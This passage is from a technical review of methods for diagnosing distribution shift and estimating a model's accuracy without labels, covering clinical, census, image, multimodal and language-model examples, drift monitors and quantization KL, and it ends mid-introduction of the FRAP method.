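Once some labels are available, a hospital can also estimate how much of its lost accuracy each change caused, which is different from how large the change is in nats. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky give a method for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, and WhyShift used it to compare states and cities.

To measure the effect of changed labelling, one has to compare error rates on the same kinds of input in both places. That is impossible for inputs that occur in only one of them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of a change in y|x breaks down in that case, and proposes a replacement. Cai and colleagues instead make the comparison on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

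s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) )

Let e_P(x) and e_Q(x) be the model's error rates on input x under the old and new labelling. The loss of accuracy then splits into three parts:

E_Q[e_Q] − E_P[e_P] = ( E_S[e_P] − E_P[e_P] ) + ( E_S[e_Q] − E_S[e_P] ) + ( E_Q[e_Q] − E_S[e_Q] )

The middle part is due to changed labelling, because the inputs stay fixed. The other two are due to changed inputs. One measures the move from the training inputs to the shared inputs, and the other measures the move from the shared inputs to the deployment inputs.

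Suppose age is the only input that matters, and radiologists at the second hospital use a different standard for patients aged 40 to 70:

| Age | Share in P | Share in S | Share in Q | Error, old labelling | Error, new labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 40 | 50% | 22.7% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 40 to 70 | 40% | 54.5% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| over 70 | 10% | 22.7% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The average error rate rises from 8.0% to 10.9% with the move to the shared ages, then to 14.2% with the new labelling, and finally to 16.8% with the move to the second hospital's ages. Changed labelling accounts for 3.3 points of the 8.8-point increase, and changed inputs account for the other 5.5.

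The split depends partly on the choice of S. The effect of labelling would be 2.4 points if we measured it on the second hospital's own patients. Cai and colleagues tried other shared distributions and found that their conclusions held up in practice, but small differences between the parts shouldn't decide an expensive purchase.

With real data, the weights come from a classifier trained to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the two sets are the same size, each training example's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment example's weight is the probability that it came from training. These weights can't exceed 1, so a few extreme examples can't dominate the result, as they can with ordinary density ratios.

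The researchers tried the method on census data, in a task of predicting who has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew its cause:

| Shift | Main cause of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, with education left out of the data | changed labelling | add education | 61% → 70% |
| People aged 25 or under → everyone | inputs rare or absent in training | collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
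| Too many people aged 25 or under → everyone | more of the harder inputs | reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

The last two models had much the same problem, but fixing one takes far more work than fixing the other. Reweighting was possible for the last model because its training data included some older people.

### Finding the patients who are affected

A model's average accuracy can fall only slightly while its accuracy for one group of patients falls a lot. Singh, Xia and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method for finding such groups, in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025). The user chooses a minimum group size and the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size had a larger drop because of either changed inputs or changed outcomes for the same inputs. It uses part of the data to find the group that appears most affected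 and the rest to test it, since a group chosen for its bad results will always look bad on the data used to choose it.

If SHIFT finds a group, it tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain the loss. A variable remains a candidate explanation unless the test rules it out. With little data, the candidates will include many variables that didn't cause the loss, so someone who knows the data has to check them.

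One such check found a fault in the data. The accuracy of a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital fell by 6.1% when the model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. The loss was 15.4% in one group, which made up 41.8% of the new patients. The number of emergency visits was the most likely explanation for the losses from both changed inputs and changed outcomes. The two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

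Another test took a model that predicts public health insurance in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the area under the curve from 0.692 to 0.730, but left one small group at 0.418, worse than guessing. Updating the model only for the group and the demographic variables that SHIFT had identified gave 0.748 overall and 0.664 in the small group. The intervals for the small group are wide and overlap (0.246 to 0.592 and 0.468 to 0.836), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

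### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The emergency-visit example shows that recorded inputs can change when patients have not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this distinction with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. If recorded listening falls, customers may really be listening less, and more of them will probably leave. Or a database fault may have replaced some customers' listening records with zeros, and those customers are no more likely to leave than before.

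The two explanations call for different estimates of how well the model is doing. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population and gives more weight to past customers who listened little. Optimal transport treats it as a change in the records, matching new customers to past ones and keeping the past labels. The researchers simulated both causes and measured each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

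| True cause | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was right, but worse than doing nothing when that assumption was wrong. When both causes were present, neither method did better than assuming no change.

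They use the system's own logs, which can record whether a database lookup failed or how old a set of figures is. They reproduce the observed faults in older, labelled data. They also reweight those data to resemble the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect. Running the model on the resulting data gives an estimate of its current performance. Running it again with one fault removed gives an estimate of the benefit of repairing that fault.

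In a simulated twelve-week case, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a failed lookup affected many customers, but repairing it would have helped little. A fault in the payment data mattered more. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening figures would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for reasons that the variables did not capture. Leest and colleagues introduced all the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had already identified them, but identifying faults may be the hardest part in practice.

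### Diagnosis as labelled data arrive

When labels arrive soon after each prediction, a shift can be diagnosed while the model is in use. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two monitors for this. The main one ranks the model's error on each new example among its errors on reference data. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches a threshold such as 100. With that threshold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs.

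A second monitor makes similar bets but uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to reweight the reference data by estimated density ratios, so a covariate shift that reweighting can account for should not set it off. The diagnosis comes from the combination:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | no change found |
| alarm | quiet | mild covariate shift |
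| alarm | alarm | covariate shift too severe for reweighting |
| quiet | alarm | concept shift |

The third diagnosis in the table is less certain than it looks, because a mild covariate shift combined with a changed labelling rule would also set off both monitors.

In tests on medical-spending records, a harmless covariate shift set off a standard monitor but not WATCH. WATCH detected a concept shift after 116 examples on average, compared with 537 for a method that tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true value. On two other datasets, WATCH was three to five times as fast.

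### Choosing a remedy

| Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Label shift | recalibrate the predicted probabilities for the new class frequencies |
| Covariate shift, with similar inputs in the training data | reweight the training data and retrain |
| Inputs that were rare or absent in training | label some of them and retrain |
| Damaged or wrongly recorded inputs | repair the scanner or data pipeline, or retrain on similar inputs |
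| Changed labelling | label new data and retrain, or record the missing variable |

Recalibration works very well when the kind of shift has been correctly identified. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that recalibration made the probabilities almost perfectly calibrated in a simulated label shift, and that using estimated class ratios worked nearly as well as using the true ones.

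Changed labelling needs further investigation because the same change in y|x can have several causes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists a changed mechanism, a hidden variable whose distribution has shifted, and biased selection of patients. If a new treatment has changed outcomes, the old labels are out of date and the hospital needs new ones. But if the hospital has started to X-ray only its most worrying cases, new labels from those cases would train the model on an unrepresentative group.

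Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than not correcting at all. In the grainy scanner example with balanced prevalence, an X-ray that the classifier labels as pneumonia now has a 67% chance of being pneumonia, but the classifier still gives it 80%. A hospital that wrongly attributed the shift to a change in prevalence would recalibrate, raising the classifier's probability to 86% and making it even more overconfident.

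Methods that adapt to changed images can fail when class frequencies have changed. Test-time adaptation adjusts a network while it is in use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) tested several such methods on VisDA-C, an object-recognition benchmark, with severely changed class frequencies. They did worse than the unadapted network.

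Another popular remedy trains a network to produce features with the same distribution in the training data and the new data. Cai and colleagues examined one such method, DANN, on satellite images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards. DANN reduced the loss due to changed features, as intended, but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels. Overall, it did no better than ordinary training.

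Matching features can backfire when class frequencies change. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier must predict each class at the same rate at both. But the true class frequencies are balanced at one hospital and 70/20/10 at the other, a total variation distance of 0.367. The error rates at the two hospitals must then add up to at least 36.7%, even if every X-ray shows its class unmistakably.

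## How well divergence predicts accuracy in practice

The bounds on accuracy loss cover the worst case, and most real shifts are milder. A measured divergence might therefore predict accuracy well even though it guarantees little. The two-axis classifier shows when this can work. Its accuracy starts at 97.7%, and each column below shows one kind of shift at three strengths:

| Joint KL (nats) | Classes move towards each other | Both classes spread out | Both classes move along the unused axis |
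|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| 1.125 | 69.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% |

Within each column, which covers one kind of shift, KL determines accuracy. A curve fitted to the first column would therefore predict accuracy for any other shift of that kind. But at 1.125 nats, the same curve would predict 69.1% both for a wider spread, where the true accuracy is 86.4%, and for a move along the unused axis, which doesn't reduce accuracy at all.

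Real shifts don't come sorted by type, and the KL divergence between the joint distributions is usually unknown. Researchers have therefore measured other distances, mostly between features, and checked how well they predict a model's accuracy.

### Fitting on corruptions, predicting for natural shifts

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, ran an influential test with 12 networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they followed three steps:

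1. Measure the distance between the network's features on ordinary ImageNet images and its features on a shifted set.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the loss of accuracy from the distance, using 11 of the ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities.
3. Use the line to estimate accuracy on other shifted sets, without their labels.

The first group of test sets had eight other corruptions, mostly blurs. The second had six natural shifts, meaning images from a different source that no program had altered. Three were new sets collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and the others contained video frames, sketches, and artistic renditions of objects.

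The distances included the Fréchet distance and a simple form of MMD, the distance between the average features of the two sets. Two others came from a linear classifier trained to distinguish the sets, the same device that can estimate KL. One was its area under the curve, and the other, called the A-proxy, was

2 × (1 − 2 × error rate)

With equal numbers of images from each set, the best possible classifier has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the features. Its A-proxy is therefore 2TV.

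Guillory and colleagues also proposed a measure that uses the network's predictions. A network's confidence in an image is the probability it gives to its chosen label. The difference of confidences (DoC) is

DoC = average confidence on the original images − average confidence on the new images

Suppose a classifier at the first hospital has an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 80%. If its average confidence falls to 81% at the second hospital, DoC is 7 points, and the simplest estimate of its new accuracy is 73%. Fitting a line to DoC, as with the distances, can refine this estimate.

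The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points. The first and last columns use the same eight corruptions as the test:

| Method | Fitted on corruptions, tested on others | Fitted on corruptions, tested on natural shifts | Fitted on natural shifts, tested on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 32.8 | 23.4 | 32.8 |
| Average confidence, taken as the accuracy | 7.5 | about 9 | 7.5 |
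| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| Classifier, area under the curve | 4.2 | 20.7 | 11.8 |
| Classifier, A-proxy | 5.2 | 33.5 | 13.4 |
| DoC, no fitted line | 4.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| DoC, fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

The distances predicted accuracy very well on new corruptions. The Fréchet distance was as accurate as DoC, and even the A-proxy was off by only about 5 points. The held-out corruptions included speckle noise, which resembles the noise used for fitting, so the test was slightly easier. But most of them were blurs, which the fitting set didn't include.

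On natural shifts, every distance in the table predicted accuracy less well than the network's average confidence did. The A-proxy did worse than assuming no change in accuracy.

Distance related to accuracy differently under the natural shifts. When Guillory and colleagues plotted all networks and natural shifts together, the two classifier scores correlated with accuracy loss more strongly than the Fréchet distance or MMD did, yet they gave the worst predictions. A correlation measures how closely the points follow their best-fit line, which can only be found from the true accuracies. A prediction has to use the line fitted to the corruptions, whose slope may be wrong for natural shifts. For example, a linear classifier can probably distinguish sketches from photographs almost perfectly, and it may distinguish heavily noised photographs from clean ones just as well. The A-proxy would then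 be the same for both shifts, even if the network was much more accurate on one than the other.

DoC did better on natural shifts, and a short calculation suggests why. Call a network's average confidence minus its accuracy its overconfidence. Then

loss of accuracy = DoC + (overconfidence on the new images − overconfidence on the original images)

If overconfidence stays the same, DoC equals the loss of accuracy for any kind of shift, so there is no slope to learn. But networks tended to become more overconfident on the natural shifts, so the confidence-based estimates were usually too optimistic. Fitting a line to the corruptions partly corrected this and reduced the error from 7.2 to 5.0 points.

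However, the correction also depends on the kind of shift. Using the line fitted on natural shifts raised DoC's error on the eight corruptions from 4.3 to 9.6 points, while the Fréchet distance did well when fitted on natural shifts and tested on corruptions. DoC also gave worse estimates than plain average confidence for two kinds of blur, and no better estimates for one network, which had been trained on heavily altered images. Guillory and colleagues suspect that corruptions are a poor basis for calibrating networks whose training prepares them for corruption.

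A later comparison gives a less clear ranking. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *CAME*, which introduces another way to estimate accuracy without labels, list errors for many earlier methods. These include a regression on the Fréchet distance, fitted on artificially altered images:

| Training images | Test images | Error of the Fréchet estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | SVHN, house numbers | 0.8 |
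| MNIST digits | USPS, postal digits | 13.9 |
| COCO objects | Pascal | 2.3 |
| COCO objects | ImageNet | 5.6 |
| COCO objects | Caltech | 13.6 |

On the altered images, the Fréchet distance had a correlation of about 0.91 with accuracy for both digits and objects. Neither this good fit nor the size of the accuracy loss predicted which natural sets the estimates would get wrong. The estimate was excellent for house numbers, where the digit classifier was right only about 25% of the time, but was off by 14 points for postal digits, where the classifier was right 64% of the time.

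In the same comparison, the order of the two leading methods reverses on CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of photographs for a standard ten-class task. There, DoC was off by 7.3 points and the Fréchet estimate by 1.0. But Peng and colleagues appear to have taken many of the figures from earlier papers that used different classifiers, so we can't tell from the table which method is better.

### Correlations on clinical and multimodal data

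In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested KL itself on intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, using models that predicted which patients would die. For each of the 132 ordered pairs of hospitals, they trained a model on 1,500 stays at one and tested it on 400 at the other. They compared its area under the curve with that of a model trained on the test hospital's own data. Outside data could help or harm. Training on hospital 199's data instead of local data raised the area under the curve by 0.06 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.04 at another.

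To measure the shift, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two hospitals' records and estimated KL(training‖test) from its odds. They did this once with patients' features alone and once with features and outcomes together. They also tried a simpler score, the classifier's average predicted probability that a training record came from the training set.

The simpler score had the strongest correlation with the change in the area under the curve, at −0.301 without outcomes and −0.300 with them. The KL estimates were also negatively correlated with the change. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, not much more than the 4% in the regression by Khorasani and colleagues. The reported p-value is about 0.0005, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the 132 pairs reuse the same 12 hospitals. Still, the score predicted the change better than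 differences in age, sex, race or death rates, none of which had a significant correlation with it.

Labels might have made more difference with a classifier that could detect a changed relation between features and outcomes. Adding the outcome as one more input to a logistic regression lets it detect a change in the death rate. But because its log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs, it can't detect that the same blood pressure, say, signals a higher risk of death at one hospital than at the other unless someone also adds interaction terms. A change in the death rate alone adds little to the divergence. Between a hospital where 10% of patients die and one where 1.9% do, the label KL is 0.089 nats. The area under the curve does not depend on how common deaths are.

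Even a weak correlation can help when choosing between data sources. For hospital 199, adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the area under the curve from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. But the closest hospitals' data also reduced accuracy for the worst-served patient group from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues think this drop is probably due to small samples. The choice matters less for some models. A neural network for hospital 443 improved slightly even with data from the three furthest hospitals.

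Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, started from a mathematical bound instead of a regression. They studied models that answer questions about images, where the answers are free text and accuracy is hard to define. Their performance measure is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

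effective mutual information = (information shared by the inputs and the model's answers) − (information shared by the inputs and the reference answers)

Subtracting the second term allows for the fact that answers vary more in some subjects than in others. If only the images and questions become more or less common, and everything else about the data stays the same, then

fall in effective mutual information ≤ H × ( √JS(images) + √JS(questions) ) + 8Δ^¼

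JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new data. H is the largest combined entropy of the correct answers and the model's answers for any one input. Δ bounds the distance between the overall distributions of the model's answers and the correct answers, summed over the old and new data. A more general version of the bound adds terms for changes in how images and questions are paired and in the correct answer to a given input.

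The bound can be very loose. If Δ is 0.0001, the last term is 0.8 nats even when the inputs haven't changed. The bound could still be useful if it rises and falls with the actual loss, so Oh and colleagues tested whether it does on four LLaVA models. They created 34 synthetic shifts by combining blur or frost in the images with typing errors or replaced words in the questions. They created 27 natural shifts by combining new images, sorted by their distance from the originals, with translations into six languages.

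| | Synthetic shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the bound and the measured fall | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Share of variation this accounts for | 56% | 32% |
| Rank correlation between effective mutual information and win rate, by model | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.46 to 0.72 |

The win rate is the share of questions on which a judge, GPT-4, prefers the model's answer to the reference answer. Both relationships were weaker for natural shifts, as in the ImageNet experiment. The first row also overstates how well one could predict the loss in practice, because calculating Δ requires the correct answers. The correlation was lower with only the two terms for images and questions.

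### Changes in what people ask language models

The questions people ask chatbots also change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned each of three fairly small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on 27 different sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models. They then tested these models on prompts from later months, other groups of users, or other places, in 192 settings altogether.

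Performance was measured against a rival model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. In each setting, GPT-4o chose the better of the two models' answers to each of 100 prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the rival won.

Seegmiller and Preum mainly measured shift with MAUVE, which is built from KL divergence. They list KL itself as an option but did not calculate it. MAUVE clusters the prompts by meaning and mixes the old and new distributions in varying proportions. It then combines the KL divergences from these mixtures into one score, which is near 1 for similar distributions and near 0 for very different ones. Seegmiller and Preum also used BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, and two other measures.

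| What changed | MAUVE | BLEU | Loss rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported |

Changing the user group shifted the data less than changing the time did on all four measures, but the loss rate was twice as high. Changing the place shifted the data far more than changing the user group, with almost the same loss rate. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one, losing 89% of comparisons on new user groups, compared with 88% for the smaller model.

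The size of a shift was a better guide to the loss rate when only the time or only the place changed. As the gap between training and test months grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. California and Tokyo had unusually similar prompts, and a model trained on prompts from Tokyo had a loss rate of 77% on those from California, below the average of 88% for places. Their MAUVE of 0.54 matched the average for shifts in time, but the loss rate for those shifts was only 44%. Seegmiller and Preum describe shift and loss as correlated but do not give correlation coefficients.

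The contrast between time and the other changes partly results from the study's design. When the test prompts came from month 5, for example, the rival trained on months 0 to 5, and the model under test might have trained on months 0 to 2. About half of the rival's training prompts then came from the same months as the other model's, which would make the two models more alike. For user groups and places, the rival's data came entirely from a different source. A loss rate for the random samples would have shown how often a model loses when there is no shift. The loss rate also doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, since a judge can prefer one of two good answers.

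### KL between the outputs of two models

All the distances so far compare two sets of data. KL can also compare two models' predictions on the same data. Engineers use it this way when they compress a language model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory but slightly changes the model's predictions.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, measure the change at N positions in a text. At position i, the original model gives the next token k (a word or part of one) a probability p_i(k), and the compressed model gives it q_i(k). The output KL is

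(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k p_i(k) ln( p_i(k) / q_i(k) )

where the inner sum covers the ten tokens that the original model considers most likely.

To see how output KL relates to accuracy, researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. All six kept their original accuracy while the output KL was below 0.01 nats. Above that, accuracy at first fell roughly linearly as output KL rose. Mathematics and code were among the most sensitive tasks, and retrieval was the least sensitive.

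The straight line makes prediction simple. If recovery is the share of the original accuracy that the compressed model keeps, then

recovery ≈ 1 − α × output KL

and a single test of one compressed version is enough to find α. Helcig and colleagues used this to compress four models as far as possible while aiming for a recovery of at least 99%. The actual recoveries were between 99.1% and 100.3%.

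This KL predicts accuracy better partly because it measures predictions directly. Both models receive the same inputs, so irrelevant changes in the data, like the scanner's logo, can't inflate it. The correct answers are also the same for both, so accuracy can't differ because of a changed labelling rule that the KL wouldn't detect. If the output KL over all tokens is zero, the two models make identical predictions and have the same accuracy.

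The other reason is that the models all changed in much the same way. Quantization and the added noise both make many small errors throughout the weights that don't particularly favour wrong answers. The general bounds are too loose to explain why accuracy was so steady. For single-token answers, Pinsker's inequality allows an output KL of 0.01 nats to change accuracy by up to 7 points. By the chain rule, KL adds up over the tokens of a longer answer, so 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each come to 1 nat, which allows a change of up to 71 points.

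Output KL would not predict accuracy as well under other kinds of change. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives the more likely one. If its probabilities go from 60/40 to 90/10 on every question, the output KL is 0.31 nats and no answers change, whereas going from 51/49 to 49/51 changes every answer with an output KL of only 0.0008 nats.

Even for quantization, one slope doesn't fit every model. Helcig and colleagues tested two existing compression methods, QTIP and YAQA, on Llama models:

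| Model and method | Output KL (nats) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, QTIP, 4 bits | 0.017 | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QTIP, 3 bits | 0.051 | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, QTIP, 4 bits | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, YAQA, 4 bits | 0.015 | 99.5% |

Under 4-bit QTIP, the larger model had a higher output KL than the smaller one but lost almost no accuracy. For the smaller model, the 4-bit result gives a slope α of about 1.2. A straight line with that slope predicts 93.9% recovery at 3 bits, but the actual recovery was 96.0%, about 2 points higher. The difference between the last two rows may be chance, since even an uncompressed model's scores vary by about 1% from run to run.

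### When size was informative

The size of a shift predicted accuracy best when the new shift was of the same kind as those used to fit the prediction. The kind can be fairly broad. A line fitted on noise, weather and digital corruptions also predicted accuracy on blurred images, but not on sketches or new photographs. In the prompt study, MAUVE scores tracked the loss rate over time but could not be used to compare a change of month with a change of user.

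To predict accuracy, distances also have to be compared within the same model. When Guillory and colleagues pooled results from their 12 networks, the Fréchet distance and MMD appeared to have little to do with accuracy. Within ResNet-18 alone, the correlations were much higher. Each network computes features on its own scale, so a distance of 10 in one network may not be comparable to a distance of 10 in another.

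Predictions become unreliable outside the range of accuracy drops used to fit them. Guillory and colleagues also tested their predictions on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its creators chose because a classifier got them wrong. Accuracy fell by an average of 87 points. With lines fitted on corruptions, the Fréchet estimate was off by 71 points, DoC by 39, and the A-proxy by 111, which is possible only if some of the A-proxy's estimates were below 0% or above 100%. Fitting the lines on natural shifts instead reduced DoC's error to 29 points, but the Fréchet estimate's error only to 69.

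ImageNet-A resembles the worst-case shift in the bounds because its images were chosen for being misclassified. If a classifier is wrong on a quarter of the images in a test set, a new set made up only of those errors has a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, from the original, and the classifier's accuracy on it is zero. A line fitted to ordinary shifts can't predict accuracy on a set chosen to make the model fail.

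The labelling rule must stay the same as well, because DoC, like the distances between features, can't register a change in it.

A hospital that expects a grainier scanner could add grain of several strengths to its own labelled X-rays, measure the feature distance and its classifier's accuracy at each strength, and draw a curve relating the two. The curve would give a reasonable estimate of accuracy on the new scanner if its grain resembles the simulated grain and the measured distance falls within the range tested. It would not apply to older patients or to a replacement classifier. A small labelled sample from the new scanner would show whether the simulated grain was realistic enough.

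## Estimating accuracy and raising alarms without labels

In the grainy-scanner example, the hospital knew what change to expect and could simulate it. More often, a hospital gets no warning of a change and has to wait weeks for the correct diagnoses. Until then, it has only the new images and the classifier's outputs. Several methods use these to estimate accuracy or raise an alarm, but each assumes that something has stayed the same.

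### Why an alarm on divergence fails in both directions

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a divergence passes a threshold. Take a classifier that is right 97% of the time in every class, and two possible shifts:

| Shift | KL (nats) | PSI | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies go from balanced to 70/20/10 | 0.297 | 0.62 | 97% |
| Every error becomes 2.7 times as common | 0.030 | 0.05 | 92% |

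Under the customary PSI rule, the harmless change in class frequencies requires action, but the harmful shift, which lowers accuracy by five points, counts as small. Better features would not help. The data-processing inequality holds for both directions of KL, so no summary of the images can have a PSI above 0.05 under the harmful shift. With enough data, a significance test might detect that shift, but it would also detect almost any harmless one.

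This happens even with small samples. Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on 14 shifted datasets, seven of which they counted as benign. A test based on MMD raised an alarm on nearly every 128-record batch from five of those seven.

### Reweighting labelled data

If labelled reference images are available, one can weight them to resemble the deployment data and measure accuracy on the result:

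estimated accuracy = Σ_i r(x_i) × 1{f(x_i) = y_i} / Σ_i r(x_i)

Here r(x) is the density ratio of the inputs. The method assumes covariate shift and needs reference data that include every kind of image seen in deployment. Under label shift, the class ratio Q(y)/P(y) replaces r(x).

Large weights make the estimate noisy. A common measure of this noise is the effective sample size, (Σr)² / Σr², which is roughly the number of unweighted images that would give an equally precise estimate. If the inputs are normally distributed and the shift only moves their mean, n reference images have an effective sample size of about n × e^(−2KL). For 1,000 labelled images, that is about 557 at 0.293 nats and 18 at 2 nats, so the method becomes useless at divergences that are small compared with those that image noise causes.

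### Confidence thresholds

Thresholded confidence turns the classifier's confidence in its chosen labels into an accuracy estimate in two steps:

1. On labelled reference images, find the threshold t for which the share of images with confidence above t equals the classifier's accuracy.
2. On unlabelled deployment images, count the share with confidence above t. That share is the estimated accuracy.

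If the classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 reference images, the threshold t is set so that 800 of them score above it. If 740 of 1,000 new images score above t, the estimated accuracy is 74%. The method assumes that the share of images scoring above t still matches the accuracy after the shift.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a tool called MOVAL. Classifiers trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident for rare ones, so MOVAL adjusts the confidence separately for each predicted class. It then averages the adjusted probabilities from three estimation methods.

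The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in points. The CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on a set whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, and tested under 95 corruptions. The skin-lesion classifier was trained on one collection of images and tested on seven others from different institutions. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on the reference data.

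| Method | CIFAR-10, one setting for all classes | CIFAR-10, one per class | Skin lesions, one setting for all classes | Skin lesions, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | – | 20.8 | – |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.5 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Thresholded confidence | 4.1 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Temperature scaling, then threshold | 5.0 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
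| MOVAL ensemble | – | 2.8 | – | 3.9 |

Across these two tasks and an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the ensemble's average error was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. The ensemble combined different methods for different tasks, so someone with a new task would also have to choose a combination, and might not choose as well.

Estimates of other scores were much worse. MOVAL's average error was 15.8 points for recall and 24.1 for precision, so its estimates would be of little use to a hospital worried about missed cases. Changes in class frequencies could also make the accuracy estimates unreliable. When the CIFAR-10 test set contained only the two rarest classes, even the class-specific methods were off by 21.7 points on average.

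Confidence also misses a common symptom of failure, in which a classifier assigns nearly everything to a few classes and is confident about it. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 scores that need no deployment labels. The most reliable combined confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. Put the predicted probabilities for n images and k classes in a matrix M with one row per image. The score is the nuclear norm of M, which is the sum of its singular values, divided by its largest possible value:

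score = ‖M‖_* / √( min(n, k) × n )

With three classes and many images, the score is 1 when predictions are confident and spread evenly over the classes, 0.58 when they are confident but all for the same class, and 0.33 when the model is completely uncertain about every image.

Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between each score and true accuracy across many shifted test sets. The average R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.891 for thresholded confidence. The gap was widest for the ConvNeXt network on corrupted ImageNet photographs (0.967 versus 0.409). These are correlations, so turning either score into an accuracy estimate still requires labelled test sets to fit the line, and that line may not fit a new kind of shift.

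The nuclear norm also changes when only the class frequencies change. A perfect, fully confident classifier scores 1 on balanced data and 0.92 on the 70/20/10 mix, though its accuracy is 100% on both. Deng and colleagues found that scores of this kind became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence remained reliable under the same imbalance.

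### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train a second copy of the classifier from a different random start and count how often the two disagree:

estimated error rate = share of deployment images on which the two classifiers disagree

The assumption behind this is easiest to see with two classes. Let each classifier have error rate e, and let s be the probability that both are wrong about the same image. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2(e − s). The disagreement rate equals the error rate e only if s = e/2, so when one classifier is wrong, the other must also be wrong half the time.

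A shift can easily break this condition. If grain makes both classifiers mistake the same healthy lungs for pneumonia, s approaches e, and the estimated error rate falls towards zero while the true rate rises. Two copies with the same architecture and training data seem especially likely to make the same mistakes.

### Comparison with a foundation model

A model with different training might make different mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP, which learned from a large and varied collection of images and text. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

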